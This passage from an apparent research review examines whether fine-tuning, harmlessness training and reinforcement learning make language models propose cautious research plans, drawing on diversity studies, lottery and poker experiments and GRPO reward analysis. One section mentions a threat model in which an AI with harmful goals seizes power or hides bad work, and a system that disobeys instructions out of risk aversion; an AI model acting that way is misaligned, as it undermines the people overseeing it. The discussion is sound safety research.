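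After seeing the sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors. Fortier and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can amplify convergence but can't introduce it.

That conclusion is too strong, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Seven copies were less than 1% of that small dataset, and developers choose the content of millions of SFT examples. A few dozen bold research plans among a thousand ordinary ones could change what a model proposes, even if a single one might not. The experiment also tested only one base model and one very simple kind of writing.

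The most direct evidence comes from Fortier and colleagues, who prompted base models without fine-tuning them. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the models continued with varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then added "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening to imitate an assistant. With this addition, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. Answers on other topics converged less. For nostalgia, the most common image made up only 16% to 31% of the answers.

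Example metaphors in the prompt had a similar effect, which depended on how conventional they were. Rivers and thieves accounted for 99% of the images for time after three well-known metaphors, but only 29% after three less familiar ones. So a base model's variety depends on which kind of author it is writing like, and it produces conventional metaphors when that author sounds like a helpful assistant.

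This could be a second-hand effect of post-training. Web text now includes many answers from earlier chatbots, and the Olmo 3 base model was also deliberately trained on instruction data. A base model that imitates an assistant may therefore be imitating models whose answers had already become less varied. Similarly, Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have needed less prompting to converge because its training data contained more text of this kind.

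*The One-Word Census* reports a case that fits their account less well. Asked to "pick a word", the OLMo 3.1 base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 answers, so its probability was probably below 1.5%. The word appeared after SFT, then DPO cut its share to 7% and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. SFT thus made a rare answer much more common, unless the base model would also have given it more often with an assistant-style prompt.

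The two accounts can both be partly right. Base models favour certain conventional answers, and the Olmo 3 comparison suggests that the choice of SFT data affects how strongly a model favours them. If the same is true of research, post-training might make a model's proposals more conventional just by making it answer as an assistant, without teaching it to value caution.

### How much variety is the right amount

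Some of a base model's variety is error, so it is an odd standard for measuring lost variety. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people instead. They estimated how often two answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means the model's answers match twice as often as people's.

On three large opinion surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers were much less varied than people's. On programming problems, where the comparison used the structure of the programs, the two Gemma models were again too uniform, but both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers. Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they had started with too little variety or too much. In the surveys, about 3,000 examples brought every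 model's median to within 10% of that level.

Matching the spread of human answers makes sense for a simulated opinion survey, but it would be a doubtful goal for research, because a model tuned to reproduce the spread of human projects would also reproduce any excess caution among researchers.

### From less variety to safer plans

Bold projects are often unusual, so a model that keeps giving its most common answers may seldom propose them. An agent choosing among the model's proposals would then have no bold option.

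But a fall in variety could also leave an agent with more good options. In a hypothetical case, 20 of every 100 plans from a base model are bold, but only 2 of those make sense. After post-training, 5 in 100 are bold and 4 of those make sense. The post-trained model is less varied and less often bold, yet it produces twice as many bold plans worth running. Something like this may happen in practice. Fortier and colleagues cite work by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models could beat base and SFT models on diversity once quality also counted. Settling the question for research would require counting the sound, high-value plans in every hundred samples at each stage of training.

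Diversity scores also don't measure how risky plans are. Twenty small experiments on twenty unrelated datasets would score as very diverse even if each were nearly certain to work. A model whose plans vary little may keep proposing one that is unlikely to work, since typical plans can be risky too.

Repeated sampling may also exaggerate the problem for research agents. These experiments give a model the same prompt repeatedly, whereas an agent's prompt changes as it reads papers and gets results, and new information can lead to new ideas. But an agent that starts from a conventional idea will mostly get results about that idea.

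Like typicality bias, a loss of variety can explain a safe choice only when the model never proposed the bold project. Counting distinct metaphors can't show whether a model's way of weighing two projects described in the prompt has changed.

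## Whether caution training makes models averse to risk

Training for harmlessness and honesty might explain why a model would turn down a bold project described in the prompt, which less varied proposals can't explain. This training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, admit uncertainty and avoid claims they can't support, and the same caution may affect which projects they choose. A small experiment in 2024 found a large effect of this kind. Later studies have found a mixture of cautious, average and bold models, but few of these studies compared the same model before and after training.

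### From careful wording to careful choices

A model that has learned only to avoid falsehoods can still recommend a risky project. It can say "Project B will probably fail, but it has the higher expected value", because that is true. But training examples rarely state the rule behind them. They show answers that follow it, and those answers also fit broader rules, such as "never suggest anything that might turn out badly". A model that learned this broader rule would recommend project A instead.

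Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which argues that developers should make AI systems risk-averse about money and computing power, discusses another way the effects of training can spread. On one hypothesis, a base model can write as many kinds of character, and post-training selects those who would plausibly give the answers in the training data. The report suggests that if those answers are risk-averse, the selected characters might also be "unambitious, timid, easily satisfied, or regretful". Training on refusals and hedged answers could select similar characters. But it could also select a character like a good surgeon, who is careful but still operates, so we can't predict from the hypothesis which way a model's choices would move.

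Training a model to have one attitude sometimes changes others. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* trained four models to behave like a character who is risk-averse about resources. All four also developed a stronger preference for short-term rewards, which nobody had intended. Both tendencies would count against choosing a long and uncertain research project. But this training targeted risk directly, so the result doesn't show that learning to refuse harmful requests has the same effect.

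### Lotteries, investments and fitted curves

The simplest test of risk aversion is a choice between a sure amount and a gamble. Suppose a model can have $40 for certain or a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The flip is worth $50 on average, so a model that takes the $40 is risk-averse. Researchers describe how risk-averse it is by its certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it prefers neither option.

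One common formula is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which gives an amount of money x the utility

u(x) = −exp(−αx).

A larger α means more risk aversion. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)]. At α = 0.01 per dollar, the coin flip has a certainty equivalent of about $38, so this agent takes the $40 but would flip the coin if the sure amount were $37.

Researchers can also work backwards from a model's choices to a utility function. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* offered models many pairs of lotteries and assumed that a model picks the riskier one with probability

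1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(R) − U(S)))),

where U(R) and U(S) are the expected utilities of the riskier and safer lotteries, and β is how reliably the model picks the better one by its own standard. Fitting software then looks for the utility curve that best explains the choices. A curve that flattens as the payoff grows indicates risk aversion. However, software will return a best-fitting curve even for a model that follows none, so the researchers also checked how well each curve predicted choices it had not been fitted to.

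Another common test gives the model $10 and lets it invest any part in an asset that is equally likely to double or become worthless. If it invests $4, it ends with $14 or $6, an average of $10. The average is the same for any other amount, so a risk-neutral investor has no reason to prefer one amount to another, while even a slightly risk-averse investor should invest nothing. Because investing less doesn't lower the average, the test can't show whether a model would give up expected value for safety, which is what makes a research plan conservative.

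Questionnaires can do better. One item in a widely used 13-question scale for human investors offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The expected values are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000, so the riskiest option also has the highest expected value, as project B does.

### The Mistral experiment

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng ran the best-known experiment on this question in *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024). They fine-tuned three copies of a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, each on about 60 question-and-answer examples of either harmless, helpful or honest behaviour. A fourth copy learned from all three sets. They asked each model 180 times whether, as an investor, it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and gave it the $10 investment test 100 times. Later they repeated the investment test, telling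 the models to be either risk-loving or risk-averse.

| Fine-tuned on | Calls itself risk-averse | Average investment | Told to love risk | Told to avoid risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 15% | $6.98 | $6.16 | $5.52 |
| Harmlessness | 0% | $5.00 | $5.20 | $0.37 |
| Helpfulness | 1% | $4.98 | $5.31 | $1.82 |
| Honesty | 33% | $4.62 | $4.96 | $1.94 |
| All three | 98% | $1.82 | $0.99 | $0.65 |

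The starting model called itself risk-loving 81% of the time. After the combined training, it called itself risk-averse in 98% of its answers and invested about a quarter as much. When told to love risk, it invested even less than without the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training creates a lasting bias that a prompt can't easily override.

The other rows fit that conclusion less well. The model trained only on harmlessness described itself as risk-neutral every time and invested $5, half the money, in all 100 trials. Half is an obvious middle answer, so the training may have narrowed the model's answers, as in the experiments on output diversity, without making it averse to risk. This model was also easier to steer towards caution than the starting model. When instructed to avoid risk, it invested only $0.37, while the starting model invested $5.52.

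The drop in investments to $1.82 after all three kinds of training were combined is also strange, because each kind alone left them near $5. The researchers interpret the drop as a cumulative effect, but it could equally be an accident of one fine-tuning run, since they report only one model for each kind of training. They also didn't fine-tune a model on a similar amount of unrelated text, which would have shown how much of the change came from fine-tuning itself.

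In a more realistic test, the models divided money between a fund that tracks large American companies and a government bond, given past returns and their variability. The starting model put 50% in the fund, and the model with all three kinds of training put in 35%. When the researchers supplied average returns from recessions instead, these figures fell to 43% and 4%. Stocks often lose money in recessions, so the more cautious model may have made the better decision in that case.

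The combined training may also have made the model less likely to commit to a forecast. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models transcripts of earnings calls and asked how each company would change its capital spending over the next year. They scored the answers from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase, with 0 for "no change" or "no information". The starting model averaged 0.124. The model with the combined training averaged 0.001, and most of its scores were exactly 0. Its scores didn't reliably predict what companies later spent, whereas those of the three models with only one kind of training did, and better than the starting model's.

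The experiment is weak evidence about today's models. It used one small model and about 180 examples from a public dataset, whereas developers use millions of examples and several stages of training. The model it started from may not have been a true base model, because a company called OpenPipe had already adapted it for fine-tuning.

Ouyang and colleagues also gave the investment test to 30 existing models, and the results show how unreliable the test can be. Llama 2 70B Chat was the most cautious when given $10, investing an average of $0.71. But it invested $50 out of $100 and $6.17 out of $500, a pattern that no stable attitude to risk would produce. Refusals made the results even less reliable, because the researchers replaced them with the average of the model's other answers. GPT-4, which had received far more safety training than the Mistral models, invested $4.75 out of $10, near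 the middle of the range.

### Base and instruction-tuned models compared

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* gave the 13-question scale to two base models and their developers' instruction-tuned versions. It also tested a maths model and a reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. The prompts were neutral, aggressive or cautious in tone.

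| Model | Neutral | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 |

With a neutral prompt, instruction tuning lowered the score by 2 points in Llama and 4 in Qwen. All six models still fell in the scale's "average" band. The drop is in the direction the caution theory predicts, but it is much smaller than the effect of changing the prompt. An aggressive prompt raised the scores of the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen by 16.5 and almost 22 points, respectively.

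The paper describes the neutral results as risk-neutral, which is misleading. Financial planners use this scale to classify people, and people are usually risk-averse about money. A model with an average score could therefore still turn down gambles with a higher expected value than the safe option.

Instruction tuning also made the models easier to steer. The gap between the aggressive and cautious prompts grew from 10 points to 27 in Llama, and from 20 to 29 in Qwen. In the Mistral experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning made the model harder to steer. Both results can be right, because a model that has learned to follow instructions in general may respond to "be bold" when a model fine-tuned on 180 examples of good behaviour does not.

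Base models' lack of a clear baseline attitude to risk can be measured from their lottery choices. The best-fitting utility curve predicted 94% of held-out choices for the instruction-tuned Llama and 83% for the instruction-tuned Qwen, but only 70% and 75% for the base models and 60% for the distilled reasoning model. Guessing between two options would give about 50%. Instruction tuning seems to have made the choices more regular, whether or not it made them more cautious.

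The paper calls the last two models in the table "RLHF-aligned", but neither is a good test of preference training for harmlessness, because one specialises in maths and the other was trained on a reasoning model's answers.

### Finished models disagree about risk

Two studies from July 2026 found large differences in how risk-averse the leading companies' models are. Every company trains its models to avoid harm, so if this training reliably made models risk-averse, they should all be risk-averse.

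Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models and 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone through unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently patients needed treatment, and dividing money among investments. In each task, participants also rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how boldly each participant acted at a given rating. This separates two faults that look alike in most tests. A cautious model may overestimate the danger, or it may judge the danger correctly and be averse to it.

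Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models' attitudes to risk fell within a narrow band near the human average, so they weren't unusually timid by human standards. None was as cautious or as bold as the human players at the extremes.

Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment training pushed the models into this range, perhaps by averaging the preferences of many human raters. But they didn't test any models from before that training, and they accept elsewhere in the paper that behaviour alone can't identify the cause. Six models would also probably cover a narrower range than 100 people, even if both came from the same distribution.

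The models differed more at poker. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play Texas Hold'em, first against copies of themselves and then against one another. They recorded how often each model chose to put money into a hand and how often it raised before the shared cards appeared. Against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 chose to put money into about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in between 18% and 23%.

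At mixed tables, GPT-5.4 became bolder and won 31% of all hands, while Gemini became more cautious and won 8%. The number of hands won is a poor measure of success in poker, because a player can win many small pots and lose everything in one large one. Gemini's average win was also larger, at 163 chips to GPT's 130. To tell whether caution hurt Gemini, we would need to compare each model's net gain in chips.

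The models also reacted differently when Rong and colleagues raised the larger compulsory bet from 10 chips to 200 while leaving each player with 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered far fewer hands, GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often, and Gemini barely changed. A single label such as "risk-averse" hides these differences. A research agent might behave like Claude, proposing bold experiments when computing time is plentiful but holding back when it is scarce.

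### Training a model to refuse long shots

Safety researchers have recently tried to make models more risk-averse on purpose. They reason that an AI system with harmful goals might try to seize power for a small chance of an enormous gain, but would accept a modest, more certain payment if it were risk-averse. Developers would have to train the system on small gambles and rely on its risk aversion carrying over to enormous ones.

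*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD to test this. Qwen3-8B, which had already been through ordinary post-training, chose the safe option only about 2% of the time when the stakes were astronomically high. Further training on low-stakes gambles raised that to about 70% with SFT and 52% with DPO.

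The 2% is evidence against the idea that ordinary post-training makes every model extremely cautious. It says little about milder risk aversion, because the safe option in this benchmark suits only an agent with a severe dislike of risk. In one of the lower-stakes questions, which *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* reproduces, the model has $70,000 and must choose between these gambles:

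- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything

The benchmark counts the first gamble as correct. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar values $98,000 and $960,000 almost equally, so its choice depends almost entirely on the risk of ruin. But the risk-averse planner in the A-or-B example, whose utility is the square root of its wealth, values the first gamble at 0.86 × √98,000, or about 269, and the second at 0.78 × √960,000, or about 764, so it strongly prefers the second. Qwen3-8B could be as risk-averse as that planner and still fail nearly every question of this kind.

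Prompting can also make models more risk-averse. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, describing a risk-averse character in the system prompt made all four models, two recent Qwen models and two recent Gemma models, choose much more cautiously. Training the models to keep that character without the prompt worked well for Gemma and less well for Qwen. One Gemma model overgeneralized and turned down every gamble in a set of favourable ones that it should have accepted under its character description. That kind of overgeneralization could make a research agent timid, although this model was trained for risk aversion, not harmlessness.

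### Grading that rewards a guess

Another part of post-training pushes models away from caution. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer should guess, because a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Training on such scores teaches a model to answer whenever it has any chance of being right.

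A penalty for mistakes changes this. If a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), so guessing beats abstaining only when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

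The model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, or more than 75% sure if the penalty is three points.

Models don't adjust to penalties very well. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) scored six models on multiple-choice questions under high-risk and low-risk rules. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, one model scored −3.42 under the harshest rule when the prompt didn't mention the risk, and −3.33 when it did. If declining to answer scores 0, the model would have done far better by declining every time. It was too willing to guess, which seems inconsistent with a general habit of caution.

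Right-or-wrong grading doesn't necessarily produce bold researchers. A model that treated a successful project like a right answer would attempt project B rather than do nothing, but it would choose project A over B if both were available, as would any planner that only counts successes.

Penalties for failure make this worse for long shots. Suppose a planner accounts for the value of success but has also learned to treat a failed project as a loss of c. A is then worth 0.95 − 0.05c and B is worth 2 − 0.95c. Once c exceeds about 1.17, the planner prefers A, even though it knows the true odds and payoffs. In real research, the main loss from a failed project is the time and computing power, which a successful project also uses. A model that had learned from factual questions to treat every failure as a mistake would be subtracting an additional loss that doesn't exist.

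### From money to research projects

Lotteries leave out most of what makes research planning hard. They give the model every option with its odds and payoffs, so they can't show whether it would fail to think of a project or underestimate its chances. They are useful for testing whether a model dislikes risk when it has all the figures. Even then, money is an imperfect stand-in for research results. A person has good reason to value a second million dollars less than the first, but a funder who supports hundreds of projects has much less reason to value a large discovery only slightly more than a small one.

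A few results suggest that risk attitudes carry over from one kind of decision to another. Most of the models Sun and colleagues tested kept their positions relative to each other on risk across decisions about drones, patients and investments. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, the Gemma models applied what they had learned to gambles over GPU hours, the main resource in AI research. The effect was weaker for gambles over lives saved or a user's money.

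The same experiments also show that the pattern can easily change with the question format. Some of the models had learned risk aversion from lottery questions with a fixed list of options. When the researchers instead asked them to divide a budget freely, these models often put all of it on the gamble. A research agent divides a budget in much the same way, so its answers to lottery questions may not predict what it funds. None of these studies tested how closely the two are related by giving the same models both lotteries and research projects.

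It also matters whose resources are at risk. Forethought compares AI systems to hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own savings but take larger risks with the fund's money because their bonuses reward it. It argues that a company could structure a risk-averse AI system's pay so that the system takes sensible risks for the company. It even expects risk aversion to help with research that is hard to check, because a risk-averse system would rather do honest work for a modest payment than hide bad work and risk exposure.

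Its concern about usefulness applies to a system that is risk-averse about the research itself. If such a system cared about the total amount of safety research in the world, it might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the chance of losing all that research, which could make the system "much less useful".

In the A-or-B example, suppose a planner gives a research result worth v the CARA utility 1 − exp(−v), which can never exceed 1. Project A has an expected utility of 0.95 × 0.63, or about 0.60. Project B has a 5% chance of success, so its expected utility can't exceed 0.05, however valuable success would be. This planner would always choose A, just like one that only counts successes. A less risk-averse planner, with utility 1 − exp(−0.01v), would choose B. Whether risk-aversion training harms research therefore depends on how strong the aversion is and whether it stays limited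 to the system's own resources or spreads to the value of discoveries.

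## What reinforcement learning on measured success does to research ideas

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) could teach a model to maximise the number of its successes, and so to favour near-certain research projects, because a pass-or-fail check rewards a trivial success as much as a major one. Something similar happened when researchers rewarded a model directly for research ideas that worked. Ordinary RLVR influences a model's choice of research less directly, because developers choose the problems and the model only has to solve them.

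### Why rewarding success could favour safe ideas

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual version of RLVR, in which the average reward is the share of answers that are correct. Training therefore makes the model more likely to do whatever succeeds most often. If the model's outputs are research ideas, the ones that succeed most often will be the safe ones.

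Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a formula for an idealised version of this training. A strategy that starts with probability w₀ and earns an average reward f ends up with a probability proportional to

w₀ exp(τf),

where τ is the amount of training. Suppose a model starts by proposing projects A and B equally often. As before, A has a 95% chance of a result worth 1, and B has a 5% chance of a result worth 40. With a pass-or-fail reward, f is 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B, so at τ = 5 the model proposes A 90 times as often as B. If the reward were the worth of the result, f would be 0.95 for A and 2 for B, and the model would propose B about 190 times as often as A.

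Maximising average reward is risk-neutral, so it doesn't by itself make a model avoid long shots. The conservatism has to come from how developers score the ideas or from how few they sample.

A pass-or-fail reward caps every success at 1. Finer scores often have a cap too, since accuracy on a test can't exceed 100%, however important the method is. Scoring a failed run as 0 can also favour safe ideas. If an attempt to improve a program crashes, the researcher still has the original program, but the reward is the same as if the original had stopped working too.

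Limited sampling matters because a model learns only from the attempts it makes. GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group, using a formula that *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) gives as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

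The formula can penalize a long shot even when the reward reflects its full value. Suppose a group has four A ideas and four B ideas, and all four As succeed. In 81% of such groups all four Bs fail, which gives each A an advantage of +1 and each B −1. When one B succeeds, its reward of 40 inflates the standard deviation, so the four Bs have an average advantage of only +0.34. Over all groups, B's average advantage is about −0.75, so training would make the model propose B less, although its average reward is twice A's. If the formula didn't divide by the standard deviation, B's average advantage would be +0.5. Larger groups also help, because with 128 of each, almost every group includes some successful Bs, and B's average advantage is slightly positive.

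An idea's starting popularity can matter as well. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, ordinary gradient training changes the log of the ratio between two ideas' probabilities at the rate

p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where p is an idea's current probability and a is how far its reward exceeds the average. If two ideas are equally good, with a = 0.2, but the model proposes one 40% of the time and the other 10%, the rate is 0.08 − 0.02. The common idea pulls further ahead. In Liu's idealised version, two equally good ideas would keep their original ratio, so this effect depends on the training algorithm.

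### Rewarding ideas that worked when run

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a written research idea into an experiment. A language model writes the code changes, and a cluster of GPUs runs them and returns a score. In one task, on maths, ideas had to improve a GRPO program that trains a small model to solve maths problems. The score was the small model's accuracy, which was 48.0% with the original program. In the other, on pre-training, ideas had to improve a 25-minute training run for a small text-prediction model, and the score was 1 divided by the model's loss (a measure of prediction error).

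They then used these scores as rewards to train Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas. The model had already been through ordinary post-training. Its prompt contained the existing code and asked for improvements. GRPO compared ideas in groups of 256 for the maths task and 128 for the pre-training task. An idea scored 0 if its code failed to run.

On the maths task, the ideas' average accuracy rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training, and on the pre-training task their average score rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. But the best idea in each round showed no clear upward trend on either task.

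Both final averages were below the score of the unmodified code, which was 0.480 on the maths task and about 0.307 on the pre-training task. Since crashes count as 0, much of the gain may have come from more ideas running without crashing. If every completed run on the pre-training task had scored 0.307, an increase from 63% to 80% in the share of ideas that ran would explain the whole rise in the average.

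Si and colleagues found other signs that the model had learned to avoid crashes. Its written reasoning quickly got shorter, whereas RLVR on maths problems often makes reasoning longer. In the first 20 rounds, ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those with the shortest. The researchers suspect that longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, which were harder to code.

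The ideas also became much less varied. On the pre-training task, the model increasingly proposed either swapping one standard method of rescaling the network's internal values for another or averaging the network's weights over the course of training. These two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. The Olmo 3 models had lost little variety through reinforcement learning, but they were solving many different problems, while this model answered the same prompt in every round.

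The scoring made a safe idea very hard to beat. The best pre-training idea in the study, which came from a different model, would have scored 0.318, less than 4% above the unmodified code. An idea that good would have to run more than 96% of the time to match a harmless change that always ran. On the maths task, an idea that reached 69.4% accuracy would have to run about 69% of the time.

The model's final ideas scored higher on average than the ideas it started with, so they were not conservative by the reward's standard. They look conservative if a crash wastes only computing time and the aim is to beat the existing program. Si and colleagues take that view, arguing that one breakthrough matters more to science than many safe ideas that score well on average.

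Many of the crashes happened because the coding model couldn't implement a complicated change or because an idea needed software the system didn't have, not because the idea was scientifically risky. A human programmer might have made some of those ideas work, and a stronger coding model would make complex ideas less likely to crash. The model proposing ideas may therefore have learned which ones the coding model could implement rather than which hypotheses were likely to be true.

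The researchers tried three fixes on the maths task and stopped each early because they saw no clear gain:

- Adding ideas and results from the previous round to the prompt did not noticeably improve the scores.
- A bonus for length stopped the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose.
- A penalty for resembling the previous round's ideas kept the ideas varied, and their scores rose about as much as in the original run.

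The penalty's result is encouraging because the model kept its variety without losing its gains. But the penalty compared wording, and a model can describe the same idea in many ways.

### Searching for ideas without retraining the model

Si and colleagues also used the same system to guide a search that never changed the model's weights. In each round, they gave a model earlier ideas and their results, and it proposed new ones. At first, half of the new ideas combined earlier successes and the other half had to be completely different from earlier ideas. The share that built on successes grew over time.

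This search found much better ideas. Within ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4% on the maths task, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. On the pre-training task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a recipe that cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

The comparison shows that the tasks had room for better ideas, but not that reinforcement learning caused the difference, because the search used stronger models than Qwen3-30B and explicitly told them to explore. The search also tended to settle on one idea. Sonnet found early that a simpler training rule worked better than GRPO and kept refining that finding, but its score peaked in the second round. Only Opus kept improving throughout the search.

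A language model sorted the ideas into new algorithms and hyper-parameter tuning, which means changing existing settings such as the learning rate. On the maths task, tuning made up 3.7% of Opus's ideas, 5.0% of GPT-5's and 41.1% of Sonnet's. All three models had extensive post-training, so post-training doesn't always make a model rely on small adjustments.

The results on the pre-training task show how average scores can favour such adjustments. Lower losses are better.

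| Model | Share that were tuning | Tuning: average loss | Tuning: best loss | New algorithms: average loss | New algorithms: best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.7% | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

Tuning had a better average result than new algorithms for every model, but new algorithms produced the best result for GPT-5 and Opus and tied with tuning for Sonnet. A reward based on the average would favour tuning, while one based on the best result might not. But new algorithms had more chances to produce the best result, because the models proposed more of them. Small adjustments can also produce the best result, as they did for Sonnet on the maths task, with 69.4%.

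### Reliable answers and rare ones

Si and colleagues compare their result to a dispute about whether RLVR makes models more reliable at the expense of rare solutions. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt has probability p of solving a problem,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) beat their base models on the first attempt but fell behind when both had many attempts. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. If a model's chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt falls from 1% to 0.01%, its first-attempt accuracy drops by less than one percentage point, but its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 independent attempts drops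 from 92% to 2.5%. A similar loss would hurt a research agent that samples many plans in the hope that one will work.

Most of the published evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looked. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically supported reversal, and it was no longer supported after a correction for testing several models. The maximum answer length also affected the results, because base models reached the limit more often. With one model, the reversal was absent at 8,000 tokens and clear at 32,000.

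Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed the reversal. They led their base model by 8 and 11 percentage points on the first attempt, but trailed it by about 2 points after 128 attempts. The two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. In a separate experiment, Yang trained four versions of a small maths model with GRPO. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained by SFT stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

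The losses came from the 2–3% of problems on which a model now kept repeating the same wrong answer, even though hard problems became easier on average for the trained models. The base model had solved each of two competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After RLVR, one model solved the first 105 times and the second not at all. If research ideas behaved the same way, training would make many difficult lines of work easier and a few almost impossible to find.

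Liu proves that if every method is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in average accuracy must make the model less likely to solve at least one problem. Suppose a model starts by splitting its attempts equally between a common method, which solves 60% of problems, and a rare method, which solves a different 5%. Under the formula above, the rare method's share falls to 6% at τ = 5. The model gets more problems right on average, but its chance of solving one that needs the rare method falls from 50% to 6% per attempt.

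The theorem doesn't apply if a generally good method can replace a specialised one without making any problem harder. A loss on one problem lets the base model catch up overall only under further conditions. Liu also concludes that reinforcement learning can't extend what a model can solve, but the proof assumes a fixed set of methods, so it doesn't cover training that creates new ones.

The choice of training problems seems to matter. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones. Hard problems did more to extend what the models could solve, but long training on them made the models forget how to solve easier ones. The researchers suggest this forgetting explains some of the disagreement, because studies that found new abilities often used unfamiliar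 tasks, where the models had little to forget. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that models need extra structure on the hardest problems, because if no attempt is correct, there is nothing to reinforce.

One experiment suggests that much of the loss of variety is unnecessary for the gain in accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model answer 120 competition problems, but used an RLVR version's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. First-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RLVR model's 19.3%. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the RLVR model 61.4%, though running both models takes more computing power. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also attributes the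 improvement to the model's choice of outputs, and found that its internal representations of arithmetic errors stayed much the same.

Pass@k measures whether a model can still find a rare solution, but not whether it would choose a more valuable problem, because the researcher supplies the problems and the metric weights them equally.

### Models that set their own problems

The argument that RLVR makes research plans conservative has a gap. A model can't skip hard problems during RLVR, so it gains nothing from preferring easy ones. RLVR may teach it to choose reliable methods, but a preference for easy problems would have to arise as a side effect. In Si and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the reward depended directly on which idea the model proposed.

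Self-play systems offer evidence on how models choose problems. A proposer writes problems, a solver attempts them, and training improves both. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes two examples, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, that start without human-written tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model plays both roles and is rewarded for proposing tasks it can learn from.

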